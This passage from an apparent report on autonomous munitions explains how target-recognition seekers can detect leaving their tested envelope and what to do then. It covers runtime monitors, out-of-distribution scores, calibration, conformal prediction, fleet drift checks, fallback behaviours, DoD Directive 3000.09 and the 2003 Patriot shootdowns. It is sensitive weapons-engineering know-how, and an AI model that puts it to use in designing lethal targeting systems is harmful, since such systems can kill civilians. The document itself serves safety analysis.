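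A strict order could also lead to deaths. If tanks approached a village in light snow, the only alternative to the seeker might be unguided artillery. Nobody knows the seeker's error rate in snow, but the artillery might well kill more villagers. A flat ban on using the seeker in snow would prevent the commander from weighing the two risks. The directive makes no exception for such a case, and its waiver for urgent need covers the senior reviews, not the duty to stay consistent with testing.

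This is a good argument for letting a senior officer make a recorded exception, if the Pentagon rewrites the directive to allow one, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to each crew. A pilot who ignores a release limit endangers the aircraft and will probably find out quickly. But a crew that uses the seeker outside its envelope endangers a bus several kilometres away, and may never learn what the munition hit.

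The objection is more convincing about the amount of detail. The lens test, error rates and full list of cells belong in the manual because they don't change between missions. But a planner choosing between weapons at headquarters may never open that manual, so the mission order should still give the few limits that depend on the day and place.

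## Detecting during a mission that the weapon has left its envelope

Orders can limit an attack only by what people know before launch. After launch, fog may drift over the field or an unfamiliar lorry may join the column, and only software on board may be able to react in time. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during a mission whether the weapon is still inside its envelope. One kind compares measured conditions, such as range and position, with the specification. Another kind estimates whether the sensor data is unfamiliar to the model. A weapon needs both because each catches problems the other misses. Checking measured conditions is ordinary engineering, but detecting unfamiliar data is much less dependable. In radar tests, the results range from good to worse than guessing, depending on which vehicles are unfamiliar.

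### Measured conditions and unfamiliar pictures

For the example seeker, a condition monitor would read the range, look-down angle and position, and compare them with the limits the crew loaded. The main difficulty is measurement error. Suppose the rangefinder's errors have a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the monitor allows attacks up to a measured 3 km, a target whose true range is just over 3 km will pass nearly half the time. Lowering the limit to 2.92 km cuts that to about 5%.

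A munition without a rangefinder can estimate the range $R$ from its height $h$ and look-down angle $\theta$, if the ground is flat:

$$R = \frac{h}{\sin\theta}$$

From a height of 500 metres, an angle of 10 degrees gives a range of 2.9 km. If the angle is wrong by one degree, the true range could be 2.6 or 3.2 km, so this method is too crude to enforce a 3 km limit at shallow angles.

The munition can't easily measure haze, so the monitor must rely on the figure the weather officer supplied before launch. The monitor's other inputs can be wrong too. Hodge and colleagues list faults such as sensor mountings that wear and start to vibrate, and a temperature module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. Given such readings, the monitor could approve conditions outside the envelope without any sign of trouble.

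Suppose the seeker approaches a dry, warm tank from 3.5 km away in clear air. At that range, it misses or mislabels about one in six targets. The condition monitor catches the problem because the range exceeds 3 km. A monitor of the sensor data probably wouldn't, because the developers designed the seeker for ranges up to 4 km and trained it on similar images from that distance.

The rain-cooled tank described earlier is the opposite case. The measured conditions (1.5 km range, farmland, and clear air) are all permitted, so only a monitor of the sensor data might detect the unfamiliar heat pattern.

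Some errors escape both monitors. A bus with a load on its roof may be on permitted ground at a permitted range, and the network may process it much as it processes a fighting vehicle. Hodge and colleagues explain that a model can have gaps even when its training data were adequate. For instance, developers may choose the training settings that give the best overall score, even though the model trained with them never learns one particular object.

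Developers can sometimes measure a condition that would otherwise stay hidden. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) points out that a calibrated thermal camera gives a temperature for every pixel, and that the contrast between a target and its surroundings is correlated with how easily software can separate the two. The seeker's condition monitor could therefore require a minimum contrast, which would help at dusk and after rain.

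### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is sensor data that differs from the training data in a way that makes the model's output unreliable. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same, as with the wet tank. In a semantic shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, typically because a new type of object appears, such as a tractor. A monitor should always flag the tractor, because none of the seeker's three labels is right for it. Flagging the wet tank is useful only if the seeker would have mislabelled it.

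Most detection methods reduce the input to one number and raise an alarm if that number passes a threshold. The simplest uses the network's confidence. If $p_k$ is the softmax share for type $k$, the maximum softmax probability method scores an input as

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

so the tank that received 84% earlier would score 0.16. The weakness is that softmax forces a class on every input, as Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, explain. They tried replacing it with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, which lets every output stay low. In one test on corrupted photographs, this improved the detection of unknown objects without much loss of accuracy on known ones.

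The energy score keeps information that softmax throws away. It uses the raw scores $z_k$ directly:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant that developers choose, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. With $T = 1$, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 have an energy of −4.17. Lowering each score by 3, to 1, −1 and −2, leaves the softmax shares unchanged but raises the energy to −1.17. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a $T$ of 100, on the grounds that the choice makes little difference.

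Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers $f$ that it computes just before the raw scores. During development, engineers record the average features $\mu_c$ for each vehicle type $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance, which *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) sets out in full, measures how far a new image is from the nearest type:

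$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and a new image differs from the average tank by 4 on each. The first feature contributes 16 to the distance and the second contributes 1, so the same difference counts for more in a feature that normally varies less.

Reconstruction error needs a separate network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the rebuilt value of pixel $i$, the score is

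$$r(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

*OSAD* (2024), which concerns aircraft in radar images, lists high reconstruction error among the established signs of an unknown class. This sign can fail on plain images, which are easy to reconstruct whether or not they are familiar.

The last method trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measures how much they disagree. With $K$ types, and the variance taken across the networks $m$,

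$$d(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Var}_m\!\left(p_k^{(m)}\right)$$

If five networks all give "tank" a probability of about 84%, their disagreement score is close to zero. It is much higher if they give 90%, 85%, 60%, 30% and 20%. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computing of running one, which matters on a munition. Monte Carlo dropout is a less demanding substitute that runs one network several times while randomly switching off parts of it.

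Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with a figure called AUROC. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes this as the probability that the detector rates a familiar input as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones.

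On large sets of ordinary photographs, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 82% for softmax confidence, 84% for energy and 67% for Mahalanobis distance. But a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs would also flag 57%, 50% and 72% of the familiar ones, respectively. A seeker whose monitor performed this way would refuse at least half of its proper targets.

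### Rejecting types the model never learned

In open-set recognition, a model must identify known types and reject everything else. OpenMax, the best-known early method, changes the softmax step. It records how far each type's training images fall from that type's average features, fits a statistical curve to the largest distances, and uses the curve to shift part of a new image's scores for known types to an "unknown" label. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) write in *COSTARR* that OpenMax and a similar method were little better than a good ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold.

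They also offer an explanation for why unknown objects get high scores. Leaving out a constant, the raw score for type $j$ is a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, f_i$$

Training makes many of these weights nearly zero, so features useful for identifying one type have little effect on the scores of others. A tractor's tall rear wheels might produce strong features, but if the "tank" weights on those features are close to zero, the wheels barely lower the tank score, which then depends mostly on the tractor's tank-like parts.

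Rabinowitz and colleagues compare an image with the average for its type twice, once using the features before weighting and once using them after. In one category of photographs, the raw score averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network was most confident about, a small gap. The combined score averaged 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. They chose this category to illustrate the idea, but the method also beat earlier ones across several networks and collections of photographs.

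Another approach is to train the network to reject vehicles that aren't targets. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, did this for radar images of ground vehicles. They trained networks on ten types of target and three types of "confuser", their word for any vehicle that isn't a target. The training pushed target features towards large values and confuser features towards zero, so the overall size of the features could serve as the score. They then tested the networks on confusers not used in training.

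A single network trained on simulated images plus 250 real ones reached an AUROC of 91.2%, and averaging 25 such networks raised it to 95.2%. When the networks were trained only on simulated images, averaging lowered the AUROC from 82.3% to 79.7%. Flynn and colleagues write that averaging helped regardless of the number of real images, but their results table shows this decline. A likely reason is that all 25 networks learned from the same flawed simulations, so they shared many mistakes.

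Despite the 95.2% result, the 25 averaged networks still gave many confusers target labels. They named 92% of targets correctly when the test had no confusers, but overall accuracy fell to 74% when the threshold also had to reject confusers, largely because of these errors.

General vision-language models, which learn from large collections of pictures and text, could avoid the fixed list of types. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used such models to name vehicles that a separate detector had found. The best model was right about 65% of the time on a civilian driving dataset that includes thermal images. The models tested were from 2024, and today's are much more capable, but a munition would need either a computer large enough to run one or a reliable link to such a computer.

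### Results on radar and thermal images

In the most useful recent comparison, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two of three ship types and measured how well several scores identified the third as unknown. They did this with each type in turn as the unknown, in two collections of satellite radar images with resolutions of about 1.5 metres and about 20 metres. Their distance-based score is a simpler relative of Mahalanobis distance that treats all features alike.

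| Unknown ship | Resolution | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest known type | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 1.5 m | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Fishing | 1.5 m | 42% | 66% | 49% |
| Tanker | 1.5 m | 43% | 88% | 50% |
| Cargo | 20 m | 46% | 58% | 50% |
| Fishing | 20 m | 75% | 83% | 52% |
| Tanker | 20 m | 58% | 48% | 52% |

Distance was the best score in four of the six cases, but for tankers it fell from 88% in the fine images to slightly worse than guessing in the coarse ones. A developer who had tested the monitor only on the finer radar would have had no warning of this drop. The figures in the table are also optimistic, because each comes from whichever of six pretrained networks did best on that score, and a developer has to choose a network in advance.

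Dropout performed close to chance in every test. Awais and colleagues note that they applied it only to the small classifier at the end of a frozen network, so this result is little evidence about full ensembles. They also found that distance scores were often close to chance at detecting ordinary mistakes among known ships. A distance monitor might therefore detect an unknown vehicle but miss that the seeker is about to misclassify a tank as a self-propelled gun.

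Changing the vehicles can matter as much as changing the sensor. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in the public MSTAR radar images and treated the other five as unknown. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 91%, but this fell to 45% when they swapped the two groups. The share of unknown vehicles that the detector rejected fell from 80% to 9%. Their own method, which compares differences between pairs of images, fell less, from 87% to 63%.

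They also showed how hard it is to choose a threshold. Their rule set it at the most extreme value among the training images. With all the training images, the detector had an AUROC of 93% but rejected only 9% of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the images, the same rule rejected every unknown vehicle and 98% of the known ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a weapon has to use one, so testers should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold.

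Choosing the threshold by testing on a few unfamiliar vehicles helps only if those encountered later are similar. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* cites research in which detectors became biased towards the unfamiliar examples used to tune them. Developers should therefore hold back some types of civilian vehicle until the threshold is final.

A detector that finds unfamiliar images may still miss the ones a model gets wrong. Rainey and colleagues studied this with four of the radar networks they had trained on noisy simulated images. For each new image, their monitor measured the distance to the nearest training example in feature space, and they set the threshold to flag about 1% of images like those in training.

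| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1% to 2% | 94% to 96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |

The clean simulated images did differ from the noisy ones, but the difference did not harm classification. A weapon that relied on this monitor would have rejected many images it could classify almost perfectly and accepted most of the real images, on which it made far more mistakes. At the steep angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

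The flags were somewhat informative. Among real images from similar angles, one network was right on 76% of the unflagged images and 52% of the flagged ones, and the other three were also more accurate on unflagged images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector can't replace a measurement of accuracy. That seems right, so the absence of a flag is no reason to use a seeker in cells that nobody has tested.

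There is less public evidence on thermal images. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) examined software that finds small drones in thermal and colour video and estimates the uncertainty in each drone's position. In colour video, the estimated uncertainty was higher when the software located a drone badly, but in thermal video it was about the same however well the drone was located. The difference held for large and small targets, and its cause is unknown. The analysis covered position, not identity, so it doesn't show that the example seeker's confidence would be useless, but it is a good reason to test thermal monitors separately.

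### Calibration and conformal prediction

A monitor that uses confidence depends on whether the confidence figures are accurate. Engineers measure this by sorting test results into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ results, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

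Suppose the example seeker classifies 1,000 test images. On 600 of them its average confidence is 95% and it is right 93% of the time. On the other 400 its average confidence is 75% and it is right 65% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

Temperature scaling is the usual repair. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax step, and choose the $T$ that makes confidence match accuracy best on held-back images:

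$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With a $T$ of 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become shares of 63%, 23% and 14% instead of 84%, 11% and 4%. The order of the labels never changes, so the seeker makes the same classifications with lower confidence.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence reliably only for images like those used to set $T$. If the seeker was overconfident by 10 points on farmland and by 40 in snow, a $T$ that fixes the farmland error leaves much of the snow error. Temperature scaling also does little to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence only from 82% to 83% in tests on photographs.

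Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. The model gives a set of possible labels, and the method ensures that the set contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the general procedure, which takes labelled images that the model hasn't trained on and makes the sets just large enough to reach the chosen rate on them, with a small correction for the limited number of images.

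For the seeker, developers could take 99 such images and record one minus the share that the model gave to the correct type. They sort these values and take the one at position

$$\lceil (99+1)\times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.70. The seeker then includes every label with a share of at least 30%. Shares of 84%, 11% and 4% give the set "tank". Shares of 50%, 35% and 15% give "tank or fighting vehicle". If the orders ban attacks on fighting vehicles, this second set is a clear reason for the weapon not to attack. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that smaller sets indicate greater certainty, as long as the guarantee holds.

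The 90% is an average over all images, so the rate may differ for single-label sets and between test cells. It also assumes exchangeability, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) makes explicit. In practice, the new images must be so similar to the calibration images that nobody could tell from the data which came first.

Drift breaks this assumption. If the air becomes hazier than it was in the calibration images, the correct type may get a share below 30%, and so be left out of the set, more than 10% of the time. Tractors are a bigger problem, because no set of the seeker's labels can contain the right answer. If 30% of the candidates are tractors and the guarantee holds exactly for the rest, the sets are right only 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of the time. The method can't warn of this with an empty set, because the largest of three shares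 is always at least a third, which is above the 30% cutoff.

### Why a monitor protects least when drift is greatest

A monitor's detection rate doesn't show how safe the remaining candidates are. Suppose the example seeker's monitor flags 90% of the candidates that are outside the envelope and 5% of those inside it. If a share $q$ of all candidates is outside, then the share outside among those that pass is

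$$\frac{0.10\,q}{0.10\,q + 0.95\,(1-q)}$$

| Candidates outside the envelope | Flagged | Outside, among those that pass | False alarms, among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 20% | 22% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 48% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 49% | 1% |

The monitor removes nine in ten of the outside cases in every row. When outside cases are rare, hardly any get through, but about half of the alarms are false. When they make up half of the candidates, nearly all of the alarms are right, but almost one in ten of the candidates that pass is outside. Operators may therefore come to distrust the monitor during quiet periods, when most of what it passes is sound, and trust it during heavy drift, when what it passes is much less safe.

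These approvals raise the error rate above what testers promised. Suppose the seeker mislabels 1% of harmless vehicles as targets inside the envelope and 20% outside it. If, within each group, the monitor is as likely to pass mislabeled vehicles as correctly labeled ones, about 1.1% of the harmless vehicles that pass will be labeled as targets when 5% of candidates are outside the envelope, and 2.8% when half are. The true figure could be higher, because the outside vehicles that pass are those that look most familiar, and the network may be especially confident about them.

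The assumed monitor is also better than many real ones. In a test by Li and Shelhamer on badly corrupted photographs, the best method rejected 90% of the unknown images. But the share of known images it classified correctly fell from 84% to 65%, so it must have rejected about a fifth of the known images too. That method also updates the network while it runs, which on a weapon would create an untested version during flight.

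Detection rates can also fall as conditions change. After Lee and Kim swapped their vehicles, Mahalanobis distance flagged 9% of the unknown vehicles and 14% of the known ones. If half of a seeker's candidates were unknown, 51% of those that passed such a monitor would be unknown, slightly more than the 50% without a monitor. An opponent may also produce inputs that a monitor does not flag, so detection rates measured on accidental changes may not hold against deliberate ones.

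Adding the condition monitor helps because it uses different information. Two detectors that read the same network features tend to miss the same cases, but how convincing the picture looks doesn't affect a range measurement. The monitor won't help with an unfamiliar vehicle on permitted ground. Limits on where the weapon may search still matter because they keep $q$ small, which the monitor can't do.

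### Slow drift across a fleet

A single munition sees too few vehicles to detect gradual change. Suppose enemy crews slowly begin to fit metal cages to their tanks, and the share of candidates that raise an alarm rises from 5% to 8%. A munition that passes ten vehicles would then raise 0.8 alarms on average instead of 0.5, a difference too small to detect from one munition's alarms.

Across a fleet, the change is visible. If seekers log 400 separate approaches, an alarm rate of 5% would produce about 20 alarms. A count of 32 or more would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. The service can also estimate how much of what the seekers meet is now outside the envelope. If the monitor still flags 90% of outside cases and 5% of inside ones, and $a$ is the overall alarm rate, then

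$$q = \frac{a - 0.05}{0.85}$$

An alarm rate of 8% means about 3.5% of candidates are outside the envelope. This estimate will be too low if the new cages are a kind the monitor usually misses.

Counting alarms ignores changes that stay below the threshold. A more sensitive check compares the whole spread of logged scores with the spread in the original tests. For every possible score $s$, analysts compute the share of logged approaches that scored below it and the share of test approaches that did, and take the largest gap:

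$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{logged}}(s) - F_{\text{test}}(s)\right|$$

With 200 logged approaches and 2,000 from the tests, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With only 40 logged approaches, that threshold rises to about 22 points, so a service with a small fleet will notice drift late. The service could collect more data by flying seekers on reconnaissance drones that never attack, because a munition that strikes its target has to transmit its data before impact.

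Analysts should always compare each month's alarm rate with the test data. If they compare it with the previous month's rate, a rise of half a point a month will look normal every time, even though the rate goes from 5% to 11% in a year.

Analysts also have to compare scores from the same conditions. The testers ran the same number of trials in each of the 72 cells, but troops may use the seeker mostly at short range in clear air. The logged scores would then differ from the test scores even if nothing had drifted. Comparing one cell at a time solves this, but with a 5% false-alarm rate in each cell, analysts should expect three or four false warnings every month. They therefore need a stricter threshold for each cell.

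Condition data such as range, angle and temperature contrast are also worth logging. The logs could show that crews are launching from further away than the testers assumed, or that a batch of cameras is ageing. These figures take up little room in a radio message, and people can interpret them more easily than a shift in network features.

None of these comparisons measures accuracy, because nobody has yet established what the logged objects were. The radar results from Rainey and colleagues show that a large change in the inputs can be harmless and a smaller one serious. After a drift warning, analysts should therefore identify a sample of the logged vehicles and check whether the seeker labelled them correctly. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to such warnings, including what to do immediately, how to assess the effect and how to fix the cause. The plan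 for the seeker should also name the person who can suspend its use before the analysts finish, since identifying enough vehicles could take weeks.

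## Deciding what the weapon does outside its envelope

When a monitor detects that a weapon has left its envelope, the weapon needs a response that its developers chose and tested in advance. US policy allows it either to end the engagement or to get more input from the operator before continuing. For a munition like the example seeker, not attacking is usually safer, although the munition still has to come down somewhere. For a battery that shoots down missiles, holding fire can also kill people. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the inquiries show how hard it is to choose a default when firing wrongly and wrongly holding fire are both deadly. Patriot's software followed programmed rules rather than a learned model, but its crews also had to decide when to trust a classification.

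### End the engagement or ask

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that can't keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. The Department of Defense expects testing, training and tactics to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, so testers have to test aborted attacks as well as completed ones.

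The rule depends on what people intended the weapon to do, which may differ from what testers showed it can do. If the weapon was not proven in snow, for example, the rule may not stop it from attacking there unless the orders rule out such an attack.

The directive doesn't rank the two options or set a time limit for the operator's answer. The natural reading is that the weapon has to end the engagement if the operator doesn't respond to its request. Mission orders should state this, because a developer might otherwise treat silence as consent.

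### What the munition could do instead

Engagement inhibition means preventing an attack when a required condition isn't met. The munition is still in the air then, so it needs a fallback. Some fallbacks are degraded modes, meaning reduced ways of operating.

| Response | What it needs | When it is unavailable or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the attack | Control of the flight path or the fuze | After the last point at which the munition can turn away |
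| Ask a person | A radio link, a clear picture and time to answer | Under jamming, or late in a dive |
| Track without attacking | Fuel, a view of the target and someone to receive the track | Without a link, or when the target is out of sight |
| Use a simpler tested mode | Its own test results and a source of information other than the network | When the target has moved, or jamming has made the munition's position unreliable |
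| Loiter | Fuel and clear airspace | On a fast missile, or near enemy air defences |
| Return | Fuel, navigation and a recovery site | On a one-way munition, or when friendly air defences don't expect it |
| Disarm and come down | A fuze that software can make safe, and empty ground | Over a town, or with a fuze that can't be made safe after launch |

A munition can combine several fallback behaviours. If its seeker detected an unfamiliar lorry, the munition could hold its attack, circle, and send the operator a picture. If the operator did not reply within two minutes, it would fly to an empty field that the planner had chosen and disarm.

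Tracking can still cause harm if another weapon acts on the track. If the seeker mislabels a bus as a fighting vehicle and sends that label to an artillery unit, the unit may attack the bus even though the munition didn't. After an alarm, the munition should therefore send the position and the picture but leave out the label.

The simplest alternative mode is to fly to coordinates from an operator, so that a person identifies the target. Disarming the weapon also has risks, because civilians may find the warhead and the enemy may recover the seeker.

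### The last moment to turn away

A diving munition loses height while it pulls up, so an alarm can come too late. Suppose the seeker's munition dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, takes a time $t$ to react to an alarm, and can then curve upwards with an acceleration $a$. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

$$h = v\,t\,\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

At 100 metres a second, with a one-second reaction time and an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, a weapon in a 60-degree dive loses about 250 metres of height before it levels out. The alarm therefore has to come at least 290 metres from the target. In a 10-degree dive, 130 metres is enough.

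The seeker's shortest permitted range is 500 metres. If the munition begins a steep dive from there, the monitor has about two seconds to raise an alarm in time to affect the outcome. The developers could increase the minimum range for steep dives, or require the monitor to finish its check before the dive begins. Once the munition can no longer turn away, it will hit something, though making the fuze safe may still prevent the explosion.

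Asking a person takes much longer. University of York guidance cites experiments where human drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. In 35 seconds the munition would fly 3.5 km, further than its longest permitted attack. Answering yes or no is easier than steering, but an operator who was watching something else still has to work out what the picture shows. The munition should send its request while it is circling, when waiting only uses fuel.

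### When the radio link fails

Some weapons can already continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could pursue a selected target on their own if the data link failed. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

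If losing the link always ended an attack, an enemy could defeat the weapon with a jammer, but if it never did, the weapon could go on attacking when it needed operator input and couldn't get it. Developers can avoid this choice by treating a lost link and an envelope alarm as separate events. If a seeker loses its link while closing on a column that an operator selected, and every condition is inside the envelope, the loss gives no new reason to doubt the target. If the monitor also raises an alarm, the seeker can't get operator input, so the directive requires it to end the engagement.

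Under this rule, an enemy who used both jamming and smoke would stop the weapon's attack. That drawback is easier to accept than a design in which jamming weakens the weapon's safeguards.

### Minimal risk conditions on the road

When a driverless car leaves its ODD, it makes a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. This stop is an example of a minimal risk condition. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* presents this as the alternative to handing control back to a human driver.

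An accident in San Francisco showed that reaching this condition can be dangerous. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice that November, Cruise said its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying still.

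Pulling over made the injuries worse here because the software had misunderstood the scene, although it is sensible after many collisions. A munition that uses its own recognition network to find a safe place to crash could fail in the same way. A network that has failed to recognise a bus may also fail to recognise the people in a field. A planner should choose the crash area beforehand, on a map, and testers should treat the flight to it as a separate function with its own limits.

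### A simple backup for a complex system

In runtime assurance, a complex controller, which may contain a neural network, runs the vehicle most of the time. A monitor checks whether a much simpler controller could still keep the vehicle safe from its present state, and switches to that controller while recovery is still possible. For example, when a drone gets too low, the monitor might switch from the learned autopilot to a conventional one that levels the wings and climbs.

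This design is appealing because engineers can prove the safety of the monitor and the simple controller without proving anything about the network. They still have to get the timing right. For the munition in a 60-degree dive, the switch to the simple controller must happen before the 290-metre point, however good that controller is.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) describes a related design called a recovery block. An adjudicator tests a component's output and switches to an alternative version if the output fails. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components fail on the same inputs, so the alternative needs a different design. They also want the runtime monitor to be independent of the components it checks, though it may use the same inputs.

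Runtime assurance suits flight control better than target recognition. A simple controller can keep an aircraft level, but no simple program can reliably tell a tank from a tractor, which is why a learned model is needed. The trusted backup for a targeting model is therefore usually a decision not to attack, or a person who identifies the target by other means.

### Leaving and re-entering the permitted conditions

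One stage of the University of York guidance covers what happens when a system leaves its intended context while still operating autonomously. Developers first describe what they expect the system to encounter outside that context. They then show that the system recognises the boundary, look for unsafe transitions across it, and choose a "minimum risk strategy" for the time the system spends outside.

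Often the best strategy is to return to the envelope. A robot submarine that has sunk too deep should rise. A car in extreme weather can't change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. Some systems fall back on basic behaviours, like a satellite that points its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the ground. The example seeker can return to its envelope by flying closer if it is too far away, but not if the problem is snow.

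The University of York also describes a system that recognises the boundary but can't hand over to anyone, so continuing autonomously is the safest option. This makes sense for a ship in a busy channel, but not for a munition, because continuing means attacking.

The guidance describes transitions between four states, defined by whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Starting autonomous operation while outside the domain "should never happen". For the seeker, this would mean enabling an attack over snow. The guidance treats returning to the domain and resuming autonomous operation as normal, but a weapon needs more care. If the alarm came from excessive range and the munition has since moved closer, it can resume, because the measured range explains why the alarm started and stopped. If the alarm came from an unfamiliar image and then cleared, nobody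 knows why, so a person should check before the attack resumes.

Developers should also record who accepted the remaining risk. The University of York points out that the people who accept such risks often don't bear them. Passengers on a nearby bus have no say in whether a munition continues after an alarm, and soldiers waiting for its support may have no say in whether it turns away.

### Alarms that flicker

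Near a boundary, small measurement errors can make a monitor switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside". This is dangerous if the weapon may attack at the first favourable reading. Suppose the seeker is outside its envelope and the monitor flags 90% of readings. If the monitor takes 20 independent readings during an approach, the chance that at least one permits an attack is

$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

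A monitor that seemed to block nine attacks in ten would block about one in eight, because every extra reading is another chance for a bad attack to get through. The real figure would be less extreme, since readings from the same approach resemble each other.

If a single alarm blocks the whole approach, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of readings inside the envelope, 20 independent readings would stop about 64% of proper attacks. A better rule is to combine all the readings into one decision before the dive and keep that decision for the rest of the approach, unless a later reading shows a clear danger. Testers can then measure how often the whole rule fails.

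For conditions that change slowly, the University of York suggests a minimum time in the "outside" state and hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning to the envelope. For example, the seeker might stop attacking when the temperature contrast between vehicle and ground falls below 3 degrees, and resume only after it has stayed above 4 degrees for ten seconds. The thresholds should favour early alarms, and the gap between them should be wider than the usual measurement error so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth between states.

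### When holding fire can also kill

The safer default depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is a real threat, $L_w$ the harm from attacking a harmless object, and $L_m$ the harm from sparing a real threat. Firing causes less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{L_w}{L_w+L_m}$$

Suppose a wrong attack by the seeker would kill 20 people on a bus, while a tank that escapes would later kill one person on average. The seeker should attack only if $p$ is above 95%. Suppose instead that a missile battery faces an object that is either a ballistic missile about to kill 20 people or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. The battery's threshold is 9%. The casualty figures are invented, and the seeker's threshold would be much lower if the tank were about to overrun a village.

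The Department of Defense directive specifies that minimising failures doesn't mean getting the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". But the terminate-or-ask rule has no exception for air defence, and an operator-supervised weapon must let people end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

A battery often has a third choice, which is to wait for a few more seconds of radar data. Waiting helps only if the extra data gives the crew or the software useful information and there is still enough time to intercept a real missile.

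### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot did its main job well in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot missiles hit two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

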